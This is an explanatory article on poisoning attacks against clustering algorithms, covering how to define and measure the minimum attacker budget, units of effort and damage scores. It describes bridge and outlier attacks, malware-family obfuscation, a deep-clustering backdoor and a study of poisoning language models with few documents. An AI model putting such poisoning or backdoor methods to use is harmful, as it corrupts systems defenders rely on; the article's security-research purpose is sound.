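# Measuring how much poisoning it takes to degrade a clustering, and comparing budgets across attacks

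## What is being measured: the smallest change that breaks a clustering

Clustering sorts unlabelled data into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the data. Marketing departments use it to segment their customers, and security analysts use it to sort malicious programs into families. Someone who controls part of the data can poison the clustering by adding or altering data points so that the groups come out wrong. The minimum budget is the smallest amount of such tampering that lowers the quality of the result enough for the clustering to count as broken. It depends on the algorithm, the dataset, and what the attacker knows and is allowed to change. Most papers that present attacks do not report it directly.

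### How clustering algorithms group points

Algorithms differ in what they count as a group, and each definition leaves its own opening to an attacker.

The user chooses the number of clusters, K, and *k-means* places K centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from every point to its nearest centre. Each point belongs to the cluster of its nearest centre.

Hierarchical algorithms start with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, which the analyst cuts at some height to get a grouping. *Single-linkage* clustering defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their two closest points. *Ward's method* merges the two clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance between points and their cluster means at each step.

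*DBSCAN* groups points by density. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and points with enough neighbours inside the radius become core points. Core points within the radius of one another share a cluster, and points with no core point within the radius count as noise. *Spectral clustering* builds a graph whose edges are weighted by the similarity between points, computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from it, and groups the points (usually with k-means) by their coordinates in those eigenvectors.

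In single-linkage, a merge depends on one pair of points, so a new point halfway between two clusters, called a bridge, can join them. k-means is vulnerable to points far from all the others. *Robustness and Outliers* explains that one outlier far enough away ends up in a cluster of its own, and since the user has fixed K, at least two of the original clusters have to merge.

### Who can tamper with the data

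Malware analysis is the standard example because an attacker can add data without breaking in. Analysts run each suspicious program in a sandbox (an isolated, monitored environment), record what it does and cluster the records. Each cluster represents a malware family, from which they can derive detection signatures. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) point out in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* that anyone can submit samples to public analysis services such as VirusTotal and Anubis, and that registered users of those services collect malware from them. An attacker can therefore supply a small percentage of the data without altering the rest.

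A harmless file may never enter a malware collection, which limits what the attacker can inject. Biggio and colleagues therefore built every injected point from a real malware sample and only added behaviour to it, leaving the original malicious instructions intact. The attacker benefits indirectly. When the clustering mixes up malware families, detection rates may drop, and defenders find it harder to pick the right removal tool.

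At least one recorded incident comes close. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the samples had arrived through a virus-sharing platform within a short time, and all of these had the same compile time. Someone had produced them by running a code-mutating tool on a single original file, but nobody knows who did it or why. The case concerns how samples came to count as one ransomware family. It supports the point about access but provides very little evidence about clustering.

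### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

The idea of attacking a clustering goes back to Dutrisac and Skillicorn's *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings* (2008). They considered people who want to conceal their activities. Because these people try to look normal, their records are only moderately unusual and form a small cluster on the fringe of an ordinary one. Dutrisac and Skillicorn showed that adding a few carefully chosen records could subvert even fairly sophisticated algorithms.

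Five years later, *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) introduced the framework that later work builds on. It describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and an attack budget can't be interpreted unless all three are specified.

Attackers' goals differ first in the kind of harm they intend. An availability attack tries to make the whole clustering useless, while an integrity attack changes how particular points are grouped and leaves the rest roughly as it was. The framework also includes privacy attacks, which reverse-engineer the output to learn about the people in the data. Separately, an attack is indiscriminate if any point may end up in the wrong group, and targeted if the attacker cares only about certain points.

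An attacker can know four things: the data, the features that describe each data point, the algorithm, and its settings, including its initialisation. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge. More realistically, the attacker might gather a surrogate dataset from the same source as the real one, for instance by running honeypots, which are machines that expose known weaknesses to attract malware.

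The budget is part of the attacker's capability. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add at most m points, and they can also restrict those points to a box of permitted feature values or to a maximum distance from some original sample. These restrictions can completely change how many points it takes to break a clustering. If the box is drawn tightly around the data, for example, the attacker can't add the distant outlier that ruins k-means.

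In the general form of the attack, the attacker starts with a set of samples A, turns it into A′, and solves

maximise E[ g(A′; θ) ] subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A).

Ω(A) is the set of manipulations within the attacker's capability, θ is the facts about the target system, and g measures how well the attack meets its goal. The expectation E is over the attacker's uncertainty about θ, so it drops out under perfect knowledge.

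Biggio and colleagues study two kinds of attack. *Poisoning* is an indiscriminate availability attack in which the attacker adds new points to change the grouping of the existing data as much as possible. *Obfuscation* is a targeted integrity attack in which the attacker alters the samples they want to hide, within a distance limit, so that the algorithm assigns them to another cluster. In the demonstration of obfuscation, the algorithm had to group 330 images each of handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s, and 100 of handwritten 3s, while the attacker shifted each 3 towards the most similar 6. Once the permitted Euclidean distance reached about 3 to 4, the algorithm grouped the 3s with the 6s, although many of them still looked like 3s to a human reader.

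Both kinds of attack have a minimum budget, but the two budgets measure different things. A successful obfuscation attack leaves the other clusters intact, so it would count as a failure if scored by overall damage.

Later work has loosened some of the 2013 assumptions. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) lets the attacker alter existing points instead of adding new ones, and drops the assumption of perfect knowledge. The attacker has the data but can only run the target algorithm and see the resulting clustering. The 2013 framework also assumed that clustering has no test phase, so an attacker can act only on the data to be clustered. Deep clustering, however, trains a neural network that can then group new data. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) exploits this with a backdoor, a trigger pattern that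 the poisoned network responds to while it treats ordinary inputs normally. On clean test images, the poisoned network kept an adjusted Rand index (an agreement score, here out of 100) of 82.1, whether the attack had poisoned one class of images or several. The attack would appear harmless if scored only on clean points, so a high minimum budget on such a score does not show that a clustering method resists backdoors.

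### Two problems on one curve

The minimum budget for an availability attack can be defined formally for a given dataset, clustering algorithm and reference clustering, which may be the algorithm's own output before the attack or the true labels. For an attack A, let S(A) be the agreement between the reference and the clustering of the clean points after the attack, where 1 is a perfect match. Injected points affect the clustering but are excluded from the score because, as Biggio and colleagues argued in 2014, the attacker wants to disrupt the clustering of other people's data, and counting the injected points could bias the result. Let Ω(b) be the set of all attacks that the rules allow at budget b, measured in a stated unit such as points added.

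The first problem fixes the budget and asks for the worst score:

W(b) = the smallest S(A) over all attacks A in Ω(b).

The second fixes a threshold τ and asks for the budget:

M(τ) = the smallest b for which W(b) ≤ τ.

M(τ) is the minimum budget. If no permitted attack ever reaches the threshold, it is infinite.

If the attacker may leave part of a budget unused, every attack available at budget b is also available at b + 1. So W can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, and M(τ) is the smallest budget at which W reaches or falls below the threshold. The sketch below uses invented numbers. The circles show W(b), the worst score any permitted attack can cause, and the crosses show the scores one particular attack reached.

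```
score
1.0 |  o   x   x
0.9 |      o       x
0.8 |          o
0.7 |              o   x
0.6 |                      x
0.5 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  threshold 0.5
0.4 |                  o       x
0.3 |                      o   o
    +------------------------------
       0   1   2   3   4   5   6    budget (points added)
```

At a threshold of 0.5, the circles show a minimum budget of 4. At a threshold of 0.8, which counts milder damage as breaking the clustering, they show a minimum budget of 2. Knowing W at only one budget is much less useful. For example, W(5) = 0.3 shows that 5 points are enough for either threshold, but not whether 1 point would have been enough.

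Most papers on clustering attacks solve the first problem. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues maximised the damage from at most 20 injected points against 80 clean ones in a toy dataset, 25 against 475 malware samples, and 10 against 990 handwritten digits. Cinà and colleagues fix which points the attacker may alter and how far any single entry may move, then minimise the similarity between the clusterings before and after the attack. They also penalise the number of altered entries multiplied by the largest alteration, which favours smaller attacks. This partly addresses the second problem, but the method has no threshold, and the size of the resulting attack depends on the weight the user gives the penalty.

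Yet people usually care more about the second problem. An analyst wants to know how many samples an attacker would have to submit before the malware families stop being usable, and has no particular reason to ask about the effect of exactly 25. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a survey mostly about classifiers, describes a decade of work on both aims, maximising the loss of accuracy and minimising the number of poisoned samples. Fixed budgets are probably popular because they require only one optimisation, while finding a threshold requires a series of them.

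Confusing an attack's budget cap with the smallest budget that breaks the clustering can cause a large error. In the 2013 experiment on digits, the cap was 1% of the data, but the clustering had already deteriorated badly at 0.2%, or about two points. Quoting the cap as the budget needed overstates it roughly fivefold. The results include a plot of damage against budget, called a security evaluation curve, so a reader can find the smaller budget. If a paper reports only the score at its largest budget, a reader can't tell whether a smaller one would have been enough.

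### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The attack marked by crosses in the sketch reaches the threshold at 6 points, although 4 would be enough. That attack alone still shows correctly that the minimum budget is at most 6. Any successful attack gives a valid upper bound on the minimum budget, however crude the method that found it.

A failed attack is far less informative than a successful one. The crosses are still above the threshold at 5 points, but this doesn't show that 5 points cannot break the clustering. Proving that the minimum budget exceeds b requires showing that *every* permitted attack of size b leaves the score above τ, including attacks nobody has thought of.

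The 2014 malware study contains both situations. Biggio and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool for clustering malware by behaviour, on two datasets. On the older one, injecting 2% of poisoning samples cut the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and at 5% only one cluster remained. Those percentages are sound upper bounds for any threshold that such a collapse would violate. On the newer dataset, the same attacks stopped doing additional damage past a certain point. The researchers suspect the smaller feature set, but 78 features against 85 seems a small difference to explain the result. They did establish that the bridges their method proposed lay too far from the clusters they should have joined. The newer data may be harder to poison, or a better choice of points might have kept doing damage.

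Exhaustive search for the most damaging attack is infeasible. With 78 yes-or-no features, a single injected point can take up to 2^78 forms, about 3 × 10^23, and each would need its own run of the clustering algorithm. With real-valued features, the possibilities are infinite. Biggio and colleagues say that finding the optimal attack on an arbitrary clustering algorithm is hard and that they rely on heuristics. Their heuristic adds one point at a time and, when there are k clusters, considers only k − 1 candidate positions for it. They also describe their worst-case analysis as giving an upper bound on the damage, which would be true if they solved their optimisation problem exactly. The damage a heuristic achieves is a lower bound on the worst case, since a better attack could do more.

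The obfuscation experiment shows a heuristic falling short of the best possible attack. When the permitted distance grew beyond 4, the heuristic became less effective, and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. Raising the limit cannot weaken the best possible attack, because the smaller alterations are still allowed. But the heuristic moved each image as far towards its target as the limit permitted, which pulled away the points that had connected the two groups.

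The 2013 figures are conservative in one respect. After each injected point, Biggio and colleagues had the algorithm cut its dendrogram where the result was closest to the original clustering. A real system couldn't do this because it wouldn't know the original clustering. Any other available cut would have left at least as much damage, so a budget that reaches a given level of damage under this rule also reaches it under a realistic one, and remains an upper bound on the smallest budget needed.

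Cinà and colleagues prove that their random search converges to an optimum in the long run, but after any finite number of queries, the best attack found so far still gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that breaks the clustering. They also prefer a faster variant that searches a smaller space, and accept that the optimum it finds may be inferior.

A lower bound is sometimes trivial to prove. In k-means with K = 2 and no restriction on where new points may go, one distant outlier gets a centre to itself and leaves all the clean points in a single cluster. The minimum budget is therefore at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because the clustering doesn't change if no points are added. With more clusters, K − 1 outliers, far from the data and from one another, have the same effect, so the minimum is at most K − 1 even if the clustering counts as broken only when all grouping is lost.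 Whether fewer would be enough needs a separate argument. If new points must stay within a box around the data, this construction isn't allowed, and both bounds have to be worked out again.

Statisticians have worked on such arguments for decades, using the term "breakdown point" for the smallest share of bad data that can ruin an estimate. *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering* (a 2013 paper) gives the convention for added points. With n original points, a breakdown point of r/(n + r) means that r additions can cause breakdown and r − 1 cannot. One example is enough to show that r additions can cause breakdown, but showing that r − 1 cannot requires a proof. Any proof that breakdown takes more than one added point has to assume that the original data are strongly clustered, which usually means that the clusters are compact and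 well separated.

*Resistant convex clustering* (2019) proves that a robust version of convex clustering has a breakdown point of at least 1/2 and at most ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for n data points, provided that the tuning parameters stay in a suitable proportion. Convex clustering gives every data point its own centre and penalises differences between centres. With 100 data points, both bounds correspond to 50 bad points. Without the penalty, one bad point is enough to cause breakdown.

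In that theorem, however, breakdown means that the estimated centres can become arbitrarily large, which is different from points landing in the wrong groups. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, comes closer to the minimum budget by comparing each original cluster with the most similar cluster that remains after points are added. According to *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, breakdown of the parameters does not imply breakdown of the classification, or vice versa. A proof that 49 bad points cannot drive the centres to infinity therefore leaves open whether they can put points in the wrong groups.

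## Choosing the unit of attacker effort

A minimum budget needs a unit, and papers on clustering attacks use many. Some count the points an attacker adds or alters, some count individual feature values, and others limit how much a value may change. The attacker also uses queries and computing time to find the attack, and may then have to build a working object, such as a program, with the feature values the search produced. Converting between these units often requires information that papers leave out.

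### Points, entries and sizes

The number of points injected is a suitable unit when the attacker can submit data but can't alter anyone else's. It doesn't reflect how strange each point is, so a point halfway between two clusters and a point a million units away both count as one.

The number of points altered is a suitable unit when the attacker can tamper with existing records. This count does not distinguish a record with one slightly changed value from a completely rewritten one. Altering 20 of 100 points and adding 20 points to 80 both leave 80 clean points and 20 of the attacker's, but altering also removes 20 genuine points from their original places, and some of those may have kept a cluster from splitting.

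The remaining units measure changes to individual values. The dataset is a table X with n rows, one per point, and d columns, one per feature. The attacker adds a table of changes ε to X, and most entries of ε may be zero.

- The ℓ0 size is the number of nonzero entries in ε. It makes sense when every change costs about the same, as when someone falsifies answers in a survey, but it ignores how large the changes are.
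- The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one entry. It limits how conspicuous a single change can be, but an attacker can alter every entry in the dataset without raising it.
- The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It combines the number of changes with their magnitude, so one value can describe very different attacks.

The 2013 obfuscation attack began to hide handwritten 3s among the 6s at a Euclidean distance of about 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker can use that distance to turn 9 pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 pixels by about 0.11. Biggio and colleagues applied the limit to each image separately, so with 100 images to alter, the Euclidean norm of all the changes together could reach 30. An ℓ2 budget is ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether it covers one point or the entire dataset.

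The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes also depend on the scale of the features. When Cinà and colleagues compared their method with an earlier attack, they allowed a maximum change of 146.87 in one experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values up to 255, and 11.89 in another on Digits, a set with values up to 16. These limits are 58% and 74% of the full range, so the smaller limit allows a larger change relative to the range.

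### Power, effort and their product

Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker's capability with two numbers. The *power* δ caps the change to any single entry. The *effort* γ caps the number of entries the attacker may change. If T is the set of points the attacker may alter, then

γ = |T| · d,

so choosing T also fixes the effort.

This effort is an upper limit, and an attack may use much less. In one MNIST experiment, the attacker could alter a single image, which gives γ = 784, but the attacks changed only 30 pixels on average. Reporting γ as the effort used would overstate it about 26-fold.

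In symbols, Cinà and colleagues minimise

φ(C(X), C(X + ε)) + λ · ‖ε‖₀ · ‖ε‖∞,

where C is the clustering algorithm, φ measures the similarity of two clusterings, and the last two factors are the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ sizes. They prove that this product is at least as large as the ℓ2 size, so keeping the product small also keeps the ℓ2 size small. The bound is loose, however. If k entries change by at most M, the product can reach kM, but the ℓ2 size can't exceed √k · M.

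The weight λ matters at least as much as the form of the penalty. The paper sets it to 1/(255 · n · d). In its experiments on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the power never exceeded 1, and no attack can change more than n · d entries. The penalty was therefore at most 1/255, or about 0.004, while the similarity score runs up to 1, so the penalty mainly affects the choice between attacks that cause almost equal damage.

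Very different attacks can have the same product. In this invented example, features range from 0 to 1 and, within each attack, every changed entry changes by the same amount.

| Entries changed | Change to each | Product | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |

The first attack replaces ten values completely, while the last makes a tiny change to each of ten thousand. Saving the data as an image might erase those tiny changes, because a file that stores 256 levels of brightness has steps of about 0.004 and would round them away.

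Published results include a similar case. On Digits, Cinà and colleagues altered one image and caused 24 points to switch clusters. With power capped at 5.94, the attack changed 13 pixels on average, and the largest change averaged 5.94. With the cap doubled, it changed 7 pixels on average, and the largest change averaged 11.13. Multiplying the averages gives about 77 for the first attack and 78 for the second, so the product alone doesn't show that the second changed about half as many pixels by roughly twice as much.

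In *Sonic*, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) developed a faster version of this attack and aimed it mainly at HDBSCAN*, a descendant of DBSCAN. They kept the cap on power but penalised only the number of altered entries, with a weight of 0.1. Under the printed formula, the penalty for ten altered entries would equal the most the attacker could gain by reducing the similarity from 1 to 0, so the best attack would change almost nothing. Their attacks did heavy damage, so they probably rescaled the count, though the formula doesn't include this step.

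When an attacker has separate limits on the number of points altered and the size of the changes, there is generally no single minimum budget. There is a set of pairs of limits, in which tightening one requires loosening the other. Villani and colleagues tested 240 pairs on most of their datasets. On newsgroup posts, altering a few points a lot did about as much damage as altering many points a little. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, one limit dominated, but the two versions of the paper disagree about which. The 2024 version names the number of points, and the 2026 journal version names the power, meaning the size of the changes. Both versions conclude that attackers do better by altering more points less visibly, which fits only the 2024 wording.

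The simplest remedy is to fix one limit and minimise the other. For example, "the fewest altered points, with no entry changing by more than 0.2" is a well-defined minimum budget. The label "low budget" is not well defined, because Villani and colleagues use it for altering a share of 0.01 on MNIST and 0.05 on the newsgroup posts, with δ at 0.2 in both cases.

### What a percentage refers to

In the 2013 experiments, Biggio and colleagues added 20 points to 80 and described this as controlling 20% of the data. That is the attacker's share of the final 100 points. Relative to the original data, the attacker added 25%. For m points added to n, the two figures are

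f = m/(n + m) and r = m/n, so r = f/(1 − f).

The difference is negligible for small attacks but grows quickly. If an attacker adds 25 points to 475, the added points make up 5% of the final data and equal 5.3% of the original number. An attacker who supplies half of the final data has added 100% of the original number.

Altering points leaves the size of the dataset unchanged, which removes this ambiguity but not every other one. Cinà and colleagues select a fraction s of the *victim cluster*, the cluster whose points they push towards another. In FashionMNIST, the victim cluster was 800 ankle boots and the target was 800 shirts. One of their settings, with s = 0.25 and δ = 0.2, comes out as follows in different units:

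| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share of the victim cluster | 25% |
| Points altered | 200 |
| Share of the dataset | 12.5% |
| Entries altered (ℓ0) | up to 156,800 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | up to 0.2 |
| ℓ2 size, one image | up to 5.6 |
| ℓ2 size, whole dataset | up to 79.2 |
| Product of ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | up to 31,360 |

The share of the dataset that a given s alters depends on how many clusters are attacked. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, Cinà and colleagues used three classes and attacked two of them in turn. If the classes were equal in size, s = 0.25 altered a sixth of the dataset, compared with an eighth on FashionMNIST.

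*Sonic* is harder to convert because it is unclear what its budget, s, measures. Villani and colleagues define s as the number of points the attacker controls, but give it values such as 0.01 and 0.2, which must be fractions. The caption of their running-time plots refers to a percentage of the dataset, but they say they follow the set-up of Cinà and colleagues, in which s is a fraction of the victim cluster. Their MNIST data had 4,000 images in two equal classes, so s = 0.01 means 40 altered images if s is a fraction of the dataset and 20 if it is a fraction of the victim cluster. For the newsgroup posts, which cover four topics, the two counts differ by a factor of about four if the topics are similar in size. The caption makes the whole dataset somewhat more likely, but anyone quoting a minimum budget from these experiments should give both figures.

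### When to use a count and when to use a fraction

The right unit depends on how the attack works. Suppose an analyst runs single-linkage clustering and cuts the dendrogram at a distance of 3, and two clusters lie 10 apart. Three evenly spaced bridge points leave gaps of 2.5 and join the clusters, whether the clusters contain 100 points in total or 10 million, as long as they are still 10 apart. The bridge points' share of the final data falls from 2.9% to 0.00003%, so the count is the informative number here.

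Attacks on averages are different. If a cluster of n points has its mean at 0, and the attacker adds m points at distance D that join the cluster, the mean moves by

m · D/(n + m),

which is D times the attacker's share of the final cluster. Moving the mean by 1 with points at distance 10 takes a 10% share. That is 10 points if there are 90 clean ones, and 1,000 if there are 9,000. A fraction is the better unit here, provided something limits D. DBSCAN can fall in between. A bridge there needs enough neighbours to form core points, so if the analyst raises the required number of neighbours as the dataset grows, the attacker needs more points too.

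Research on language models shows that measuring attacker effort as a fraction of the training data can be badly misleading. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). Earlier studies of such poisoning had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of malicious documents needed stayed nearly constant regardless of dataset size. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so applying the smallest dataset's percentage to the largest would overstate the number of documents needed roughly 43-fold.

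That study doesn't concern clustering, so it can't show which clustering attacks follow the same pattern. A direct test would find the minimum budget at several dataset sizes and check whether the count or the fraction stayed stable. Villani and colleagues varied the size of artificial datasets from 500 to 5,000 points, but they held the altered share at 10% and measured running time, so their results don't show which one stays stable.

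How the defender collects the data also matters. If an analyst clusters a random 1% of incoming samples, an attacker must submit about 300 bridges to get an average of three into the analysed data. Sampling reduces the number of attacker samples but leaves their fraction of the data roughly the same.

If a paper reports the count, the dataset size and the cluster sizes, readers can work out any fraction they want. They can't recover the count from a percentage alone.

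### Queries and computing time

Queries and computing time measure the effort of finding an attack, which can be unrelated to how much of the data the attack changes. Cinà and colleagues allowed 110 queries per attack on FashionMNIST whether it altered 8 images or 480. Queries matter most when the attacker has to test the attack on someone else's system. If a service regroups its data once a day, 110 queries take nearly four months. An attacker with a private copy of the data and the algorithm can run the same tests unnoticed and needs only computing time.

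More queries don't necessarily cause more damage. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the k − 1 candidate bridges between k clusters. The most thorough method ran the clustering once for each candidate. On the digits, that meant two runs for the first injected point and up to 99 for later ones, because the number of clusters quickly rose to its cap of 100. Two other methods estimated the effect of each bridge without rerunning the clustering and did almost exactly the same damage. On the malware data, one of these two eventually did more damage than the thorough method. It could start a bridge between clusters too far apart for one point to join, which the thorough method rejected because the first point had no immediate effect.

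Computing time depends heavily on the implementation. *Sonic* tests candidate attacks on a surrogate algorithm that updates only the altered points instead of regrouping everything. On MNIST, Villani and colleagues found this 27 times faster than rerunning HDBSCAN* when 1% of the data was under attack, and 8 to 10 times faster at 10%, with very similar damage. The speed advantage disappeared on datasets with fewer than about 500 points or 200 features.

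A cap on search time affects how close a search gets to the minimum budget, but not the minimum itself. On CIFAR-10, for example, Villani and colleagues tested only 9 values for each limit because attacking HDBSCAN* directly took so much computing. It is therefore best to report the amount of searching next to the budget, as in "200 altered points, found within 110 queries".

### Valid ranges and outliers

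A *box constraint* keeps every feature within a valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel. An *outlier constraint* keeps the attacker's points from standing out too much from the rest of the data. Both limit which attacks are allowed, so they are part of the budget even when the reported figure is just "one point". Tightening either constraint can raise the minimum budget but never lower it.

The two constraints rule out different changes. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2020), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, alter one point near the boundary between two clusters so that several untouched points switch sides. They choose the size of the change so that the altered point doesn't count as an outlier. But Cinà and colleagues point out that some of the resulting pixel values exceeded the valid maximum, so no ordinary image file could contain them.

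Clipping the pixels to the valid range reduced the number of points in the wrong cluster from 11 to 9 for one pair of digits in MNIST and from 24 to 21 for one pair in Digits. The number didn't change for the other two pairs. All these attacks have a budget of one altered point, yet in two of the four cases part of the damage depended on impossible pixel values.

The opposite failure occurred in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues placed random points inside the smallest box containing all the digits. Every value was valid, but the images looked like noise, and the algorithm put each one in a cluster of its own. With 784 features, nearly all of the box is far from any real digit. An outlier constraint would not have weakened this attack, because these outliers did no damage, unlike the distant outlier that ruins k-means.

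An outlier constraint also requires a guess about which detector the defender uses. Different detectors flag different points, so a budget that includes such a constraint should name the detector and its cutoff.

### Building real objects from feature vectors

Searching for an attack usually yields a feature vector, a list of numbers describing the point the attacker wants. The attacker then has to produce an actual program, image or document with those features. Biggio and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and its difficulty varies widely.

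When the features are pixels, translating a change in the features into a change to the sample takes almost no work. It was also fairly easy in the 2013 malware experiment, which used six features of a program's web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. Biggio and colleagues report that they could translate changes in these values directly into changes to the samples.

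The 2014 attack on Malheur was harder because the attacker could only add behaviour to existing malware. This is a box constraint, with each program's original feature values as the lower limits. Biggio and colleagues also scaled the yes-or-no features so that each vector had length 1.

This scaling makes ℓ0 misleading. Suppose a program has 15 features present, each with a value of 1/√15, or about 0.258. If the attacker adds a behaviour that switches on one more feature, all 16 values become 0.25. The attacker has made one change, but the ℓ0 size of the change is 16. Counting added behaviours before scaling gives a better measure of the attacker's effort.

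The problem is hardest when software has compressed the data. Cinà and colleagues represented each newsgroup post by 80 numbers derived from its words, and changing one of those numbers doesn't correspond to any particular edit. For CIFAR-10, they altered features that a neural network had extracted from the photographs, then reconstructed images from the altered features. Villani and colleagues reduced each post to 150 numbers with UMAP, a method that computes its coordinates from the whole collection. An attacker would have to write a post that UMAP places at the intended coordinates, and rewriting it could also change the coordinates of everyone else's posts.

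Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum budget, but an attack on feature vectors gives one only for an attacker who can set the features directly. An attacker who has to supply real posts may need a larger budget, or no budget may be enough. The upper bound also holds for real attackers if the search is restricted from the start to vectors they can build, as Biggio and colleagues did for malware in 2014.

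## Choosing the damage score and the threshold

The minimum budget depends on the damage score as much as on the attack. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for comparing two clusterings, and the same attack can look severe on one and mild on another.

Suppose 100 points belong to two true groups of 50, and two different attacks change how they are clustered. The *merge* puts all 100 points into a single cluster, so an analyst can no longer tell the groups apart. The *split* breaks each group into five clusters of ten without mixing the groups, so every cluster is pure, but the analyst sees ten groups instead of two.

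Most scores start from a contingency table. Its entry nᵢⱼ is the number of points in both group i of the reference clustering and cluster j after the attack. Group i has aᵢ points, cluster j has bⱼ points, and the total is n. The merge gives a table with one column, containing 50 and 50. The split gives ten columns, each with a 10 and a 0.

### Matching clusters to groups

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so a direct comparison of labels is meaningless. *Matched accuracy* first pairs each reference group with at most one cluster, choosing the pairing that makes the score as high as possible:

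matched accuracy = (1/n) · the largest possible sum of nᵢⱼ over one-to-one pairings.

After the merge, the single cluster can pair with only one group, so the accuracy is 0.50. After the split, only two of the ten clusters can pair with a group. Together they contain 20 points, so the accuracy is 0.20.

The lowest possible accuracy depends on the number of groups. With two equal groups and two clusters, it can't fall below 0.5, because swapping which cluster is matched to which group turns an accuracy of 0.4 into 0.6. It reaches 0.5 only if each cluster is split evenly between the groups. With ten equal groups, putting everything in one cluster gives an accuracy of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore much harder to reach in a two-cluster experiment than in a ten-cluster one.

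*Purity* drops the one-to-one rule and credits each cluster with its most common group:

purity = (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ nᵢⱼ.

The merge has a purity of 0.50, and the split has a purity of 1. Splitting never lowers purity, so even an attack that leaves every point in its own cluster would produce a clustering with a purity of 1.

Some papers define purity the other way round. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) describes it as a mapping from each true group to its best cluster, which gives the merge a score of 1 and the split 0.20. Two papers that both report "purity" can therefore rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. In their 2014 malware study, Biggio and colleagues used both versions, calling them precision (π) and recall (ρ), and combined them into the F-measure, 2πρ/(π + ρ), which is 0.67 for the merge and 0.33 for the split.

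Fränti prefers the *centroid index*, a score that counts whole clusters. It maps each cluster centre in one clustering to the nearest centre in the other, counts the centres that nothing maps to, repeats this in the opposite direction, and takes the larger count. A generalised version uses shared points instead of centres, and gives 1 for the merge (one group has no cluster of its own) and 8 for the split (eight surplus clusters). These numbers are easy to interpret, but a centroid index of 0 doesn't rule out errors at the boundaries between clusters.

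### Counting pairs of points

Another family of scores looks at pairs of points and asks whether each pair is together or apart. Let P be the number of pairs in total, P_ref the number together in the reference clustering, P_att the number together after the attack, and P_both the number together in both. The *Rand index* is the share of pairs on which the two clusterings agree:

Rand = (P − P_ref − P_att + 2 · P_both)/P.

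In the example, P is 4,950 and P_ref is 2,450. The merge puts all pairs together, so it agrees with the reference only on the 2,450 pairs that belong together, and the Rand index is 0.495. The split keeps 450 of those pairs together and leaves all 2,500 pairs from different groups apart, so its Rand index is 0.596.

When there are many clusters, almost every pair of points is separated in both clusterings, so the Rand index is high whatever the attacker does. Suppose 1,000 points form 100 groups of ten, and an attack reshuffles them at random into 100 clusters of ten. Points from the same group stay together only by chance, yet the expected Rand index is 0.98. The Rand index is the only score that Fränti advises against outright.

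The distance that Biggio and colleagues maximised in 2013 is the Rand index in another form. Let Y be a matrix with one row per point and one column per cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and 0 elsewhere. The entry of YYᵀ for two points is then 1 if they share a cluster and 0 if they don't. With Y′ for the clustering after the attack, the distance is

d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An entry of the difference is 1 or −1 if the clusterings disagree about that pair, and 0 if they agree. Squaring removes the sign, so d² is the number of disagreements. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, once in each order, and the diagonal contributes nothing because every point shares a cluster with itself. Hence

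d² = n(n − 1)(1 − Rand).

The merge wrongly joins 2,500 pairs, so d = √5,000 = 70.7. The split wrongly separates 2,000 pairs, so d = √4,000 = 63.2.

Biggio and colleagues describe the distance as the number of pairs that changed, so they understate their own 2014 result. On the newer malware data, the distance reached 250 with 329 samples, which they read as 250 changed pairs. By their formula, a distance of 250 means 250² = 62,500 changed ordered pairs, or 31,250 of the 53,956 distinct pairs. The attack changed about 58% of all pairs, and the Rand index was about 0.42.

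The distance also grows with the size of the dataset. If the two groups had 500 points each instead of 50, merging them would give a distance of 707 instead of 70.7, although the damage would otherwise be the same. A distance threshold therefore can't carry over between datasets of different sizes. Dividing d by √(n(n − 1)) removes the dependence on size and gives √(1 − Rand).

That correction doesn't remove the Rand index's bias. Statisticians know d² as the Mirkin metric, and *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) mentions an earlier study of 26 scores that found both the Rand and Mirkin indexes biased in ways that depend on the reference clustering. In the example with 100 groups of ten, the random reshuffle has an expected distance of about 134 and merging everything has a distance of 995, although both destroy the grouping. When there are many clusters, an attacker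 who maximises this distance will tend to merge them, because merging changes more pairs.

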